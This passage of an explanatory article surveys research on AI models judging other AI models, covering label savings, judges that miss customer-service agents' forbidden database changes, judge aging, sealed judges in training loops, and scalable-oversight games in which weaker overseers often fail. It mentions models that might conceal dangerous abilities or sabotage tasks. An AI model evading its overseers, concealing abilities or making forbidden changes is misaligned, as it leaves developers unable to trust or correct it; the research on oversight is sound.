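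No other judge with that agreement rate could do better. Agreement and the model's accuracy both include the right answers that the judge accepts. Agreement also includes the wrong answers it rejects, while accuracy includes the right answers it rejects. If agreement is no higher than accuracy, the judge must therefore reject at least as many right answers as wrong ones, so at least half of the rejected answers are right. Because agreement must be at least 50%, at least half of the accepted answers are right too.

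When *r* is at least one half, *r*(1 − *r*) is at least half of (1 − *r*), the group's share of wrong answers. Averaged over both groups, it is therefore at least half of the model's error rate, (1 − *a*)/2. Dividing by *a*(1 − *a*) gives

share of labels still needed ≥ 1/(2*a*) ≥ 1/2

For a model with 90% accuracy, this is 0.56, as in the example.

High agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of labels needed. A judge that accepts nine in ten of this model's answers at random agrees with the truth 82% of the time. It also gives the correct overall accuracy on average, because its errors cancel out, but the developer can't know in advance that they will. Its verdicts save no labels, because the accepted and rejected groups contain the same share of right answers.

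Dorner and colleagues tested leading models of the time as judges on MMLU and on the chatbot comparisons in MT-Bench. At best, the judges reduced the number of ground-truth labels needed by less than half, and often by much less, except in some cases where leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting a judge express uncertainty instead of giving a plain verdict increased the reduction, but it stayed below half when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

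The limit is less strict when checking an answer is easier than producing one. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades, the theorem allows it to reduce the number of labels needed by up to three quarters. An older model could be much more useful for checking a completed Sudoku grid than for checking an obscure fact. The theorem applies only to measurement, and a weaker model can still help train a stronger one, as the weak-to-strong experiments showed.

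### When the judge is stronger than the model

A judge more capable than the graded model can in principle save more labels, but it may still miss the errors that matter most. Im (2026) tested this in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* with text-based customer service agents for an airline and a shop. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini handled 2,160 conversations and could change bookings and orders. Some customers asked for things that company policy did not allow, such as cancelling an ineligible ticket, and the agent was supposed to refuse.

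Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations. In 11, the agent had changed the database when it should have made no changes. In 55, it had done everything correctly. Three judges of increasing ability then read the full conversations, with and without the company's policy.

| Judge | Forbidden changes passed, out of 11 | Correct conversations failed, out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
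| GPT-4.1 mini, with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1, with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule, no model | 0 | 2 |

The simple rule compares whether the task called for a change with whether the agent made one. Someone must specify in advance whether the task calls for a change, and the rule can't tell whether an expected change was the right one. It missed 25 conversations in which the agent made an expected change wrongly or at the wrong time. But it caught every forbidden change, while GPT-5.6 Sol caught them all only when it also marked most of the correct conversations as failures.

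Sol without the policy agreed with people about whether the agent had handled the request correctly in an estimated 74% of conversations. The agents had handled the request correctly in about 57%, so the halving limit doesn't apply. But with Sol's error rates, the formula for labels reduces the number needed by only about 22%, from 1,000 to 780. Eleven forbidden changes are too few to estimate a miss rate precisely, and one of the two people labelling was the study's author. Sol was also much newer than these agents, an advantage that a model judging its successor would not have.

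Im also found a failure that had little to do with the judge's ability. A model that checked changes before the agent made them received a shortened record of the conversation. In two cases Im traced, the shortening had removed an order's status or the customer's identity check, and the model rejected legitimate requests. A newer judge would not have restored the missing text.

### How quickly a judge dates

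A fixed judge can lose accuracy as the models it grades change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this with text in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They trained judges on answers from four older, weaker models and tested them on answers from five stronger models, most of which came out a few months later. Each test pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model, and the judge had to pick the right one in both orders.

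On hard maths questions, all nine combinations of judge and training method did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges trained on answers from the stronger models did better on those answers, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. They also remained useful for older models, scoring between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better than the original judges.

Old judges could sometimes be updated instead of replaced. When Singh and colleagues continued training three old judges on the new answers, two came within a point of judges trained only on new answers, and the third remained 3.3 points behind. This is good evidence for updating judges over time, but these judges learned from known answers, so it does not show that a judge can update itself. Most of the judges were also less accurate on questions that had not appeared in training, in one case by 10.2 points.

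Faster progress shortens the time before a judge needs updating. In November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, a six-month-old judge faces about as much change as a year-old judge did in the earlier period. The estimate concerns general progress on such tasks, so a developer can't use it to calculate how much accuracy a particular visual judge will lose.

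### Deciding whether to keep a new version

To decide whether to keep a new version of a model, a developer only has to know whether it is better than the old one. But the evidence often comes from the same judge that guided the training. In *Keep or Roll Back?*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences for models that use camera images to control a robot arm or to drive, both in simulation.

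In each round, the current version makes many attempts at its task, a judge selects the good ones, and the model trains on them. A judge then compares the new version with the old one, and the system keeps the new version or rolls back. Huang and colleagues ran this process with two different judges making the final comparison. One was the judge inside the loop, which they updated as the model changed. The other was a sealed judge outside the loop, and the training process had no access to its data, settings or schedule.

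For the robot arm, the sealed judge was the simulator's own test of whether an object had reached the basket. For driving, it was a rule-based score between 0 and 1, computed on images from Boston, a city excluded from the training data. Neither judge was a more capable model. Sealing therefore combined an outside check with test conditions to which the model could not adapt.

A loop's reported gain can exceed the sealed gain for two reasons:

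reported gain − sealed gain = (reported gain − true gain on the loop's data) + (true gain on the loop's data − sealed gain)

The first bracketed term is judge error, which a better judge would reduce. The second is the transfer gap, which arises when a real improvement on familiar data does not carry over to new conditions. A better judge can't detect this gap if it has only the familiar data.

The next table shows what each judge kept over five rounds per run. Its last two columns use the sealed judge's measurements to identify mistakes, so they do not apply to the sealed judge itself.

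| Task | Who decided | Runs | Versions kept | Worse versions kept | Real gains rolled back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Sealed judge | 9 | 12 | n/a | n/a |
| Robot arm | Judge inside the loop | 9 | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Robot arm | True success on the loop's test conditions | 9 | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| Driving | Sealed judge | 3 | 0 | n/a | n/a |
| Driving | Judge inside the loop | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

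For the robot arm, the problem was judge error. In one round, the judge inside the loop accepted 65 of 196 failures because the arm was holding the object at the edge of the basket, which looked like success. Updating the judge made little difference overall. Using a judge frozen before the loop began would have changed only 7 of 114 decisions and would not have changed the version any run ended with. In one run, an update made the judge worse. The new training data contained no failures, and the judge then failed to recognise the next version's failures.

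The robot arm improved despite these mistakes. On fresh trials, its success rate rose by an average of 21 points with the inside judge and 18 with the sealed one. From new starting positions, the gains shrank to 2 and 6 points, respectively.

In driving, most of the trouble came from the transfer gap. In a further test by Huang and colleagues that began with a better model, the new versions' scores rose by 0.047 to 0.058 on the images the loop used for evaluation but fell by 0.075 to 0.107 in Boston. A perfectly accurate judge given only the loop's images would have kept 8 of the 15 new versions, all of them worse in Boston. Much of the loss also appeared on new drives in the cities used for training, so the unfamiliar city was only part of the cause.

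Huang and colleagues tried five ready-made visual judges for the robot arm (four general VLMs and a model designed to score robots). In the round with the misleading failures, only two of the five accepted fewer failures than the loop's own judge. The largest, Qwen3-VL-32B, accepted only 3% of failures but recognised only 69% of real successes. All five matched the correct decision to keep or roll back less often than the loop's own judge.

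The sealed judge compares the two versions on one test condition at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough. If the conditions are independent draws, the chance of accepting a version that is no better is at most 5% per decision. On 76 pairs of driving models with known differences, it accepted 11 of 12 real gains and none of 59 losses. It rolled back whenever the result remained unclear.

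Being this cautious can mean missing small gains. In a driving loop designed to produce real gains, the average score rose from 0.638 to 0.674 with the sealed judge and to 0.649 with the inside judge. It reached 0.689 when decisions were based on true scores from the loop's own images, because those decisions also accepted small gains that the sealed judge left undecided. Accurate evidence from inside the loop can therefore be enough when gains carry over to new conditions, but the developer has to test elsewhere to find out whether they do.

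Outside evidence is much scarcer when there is no simulator. Huang and colleagues also tested two versions of a published driving model in a real van, without telling the safety driver which was which. In all six pairs of drives on the main route, the version that scored higher in simulation got further into a bend, by 10.4 metres on average. Neither version completed the bend, and six pairs were too few for the sequential test to be conclusive.

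### Certifying that a new model is safe

A safety certificate requires evidence that a serious fault is absent or very rare. If a fault appears in a share *φ* of conversations and the judge catches a share *d* of its appearances, the chance of seeing no faults in *n* independent conversations is

(1 − *φd*)ⁿ

With a perfect judge, a developer needs about 3,000 conversations without a detected fault to be 95% confident that the fault occurs less than once in 1,000. If the judge catches 5 faults in 11, as Sol did with forbidden changes, the developer needs about 6,600. If it never catches the fault, no number of conversations is enough. To calculate the number, the developer must first measure *d*, the share of faults the judge catches, using faults that people or another outside check have identified.

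*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies how oversight changes when the system under test is more capable than its overseer. The paper treats oversight as a game and rates the players with Elo scores, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect about 9% of the available points. A player's rating in these games rises with its general ability, but levels off at the low end, where the player is too weak to play competently, and at the high end, where extra ability no longer helps.

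The four games are text-based. With a gap of 400 Elo points in general ability, oversight succeeded at these rates:

| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates come from a theoretical study of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. They fall further as the systems get stronger. The large difference between the rates for Debate and the other games suggests that the form of oversight matters as well as the gap in strength between the models, but even the Debate rate would be far too low for certification.

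These rates come from contests in which the system under test is trying to win. A VLM that misreads a chart is not trying to hide the mistake, so it may be easier to catch. The work of Engels and colleagues applies more directly to a model that might conceal a dangerous ability or sabotage its task. None of the studies covered here includes a visual version of the experiment, so the rates should not be used as estimates for image tasks.

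### A fault that survives three generations

In nested oversight, a later judge can catch a fault that an earlier one missed, unless both miss the same faults. In a made-up example, three successive models have the same fault, and a different judge checks each model. Each judge misses such faults 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, the fault survives all three checks in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of cases. If they all miss the same faults, it survives in 20% of cases, and the second and third checks add nothing.

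Partly shared misses are almost as bad as fully shared ones. Suppose 10% of faults are invisible to every judge, and each judge independently misses some of the others, for a total miss rate of 20%. About 10.1% of faults then survive all three checks. More generations of judges would remove most of the extra 0.1 percentage points but would never bring the figure below 10%.

Successive models from one developer may well make the same mistakes, since even models from different developers do. Kohli's nine judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. In about half of the cases where all nine were wrong, they labelled two sentences as contradictory when people did not.

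A new judge can also miss the same faults as an earlier one if it was trained on captions the earlier judge approved, or if it uses the same vision encoder. It is therefore useful to test a new judge on faults that earlier judges missed and that people or a different kind of check found. On a random sample, it could score well on average and still miss these faults.

### Who should evaluate the next model

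The main argument for automated evaluation is speed. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* argues that researchers cannot build and verify harder tests quickly enough to match progress in leading models. Citing the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, it explains how evaluations help identify models that may need stronger safeguards. A late or uninformative test could therefore delay a safeguard. Some supporters of self-judging add that people may become unable to assess very capable models at all.

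Dorner and colleagues criticize model judges but still see a use for them. They point out that halving the number of labels is still valuable, and that savings can be larger for weaker models, which many applications use because they cost less. Their theorem also applies to human judges, so labels from crowdworkers who are less accurate than the new model are a poor substitute for expert labels.

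Supporters of independent evaluation argue that a developer needs evidence from outside the improvement process. Huang and colleagues go beyond recommending a separate test set and conclude that the sealed judge must decide which versions to keep. In their experiments, sealed scores were available, but the loop still kept worse versions when the inside judge had the final say. Im similarly advises against basing a release on an unvalidated judge's score, and recommends recording every change an agent makes so that simple rules can check it.

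METR could examine internal Anthropic data for its November assessment, and in a separate review it concluded that the company's August risk report had understated how much progress was accelerating. But before publication, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, so other researchers have to rely on METR's judgement for much of the argument.

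An outside organisation may still miss the same faults as the developer if it uses the developer's current model as its judge. The developer can avoid that problem with human-labelled tests kept strictly separate from model development, but outsiders still have to trust it to report bad results. For a VLM that writes captions, a stronger arrangement would be for an outside evaluator to use photographs that people have labelled and the developer has never seen. The evaluator would need new photographs for later versions, including the kinds of scene in which earlier judges missed mistakes.
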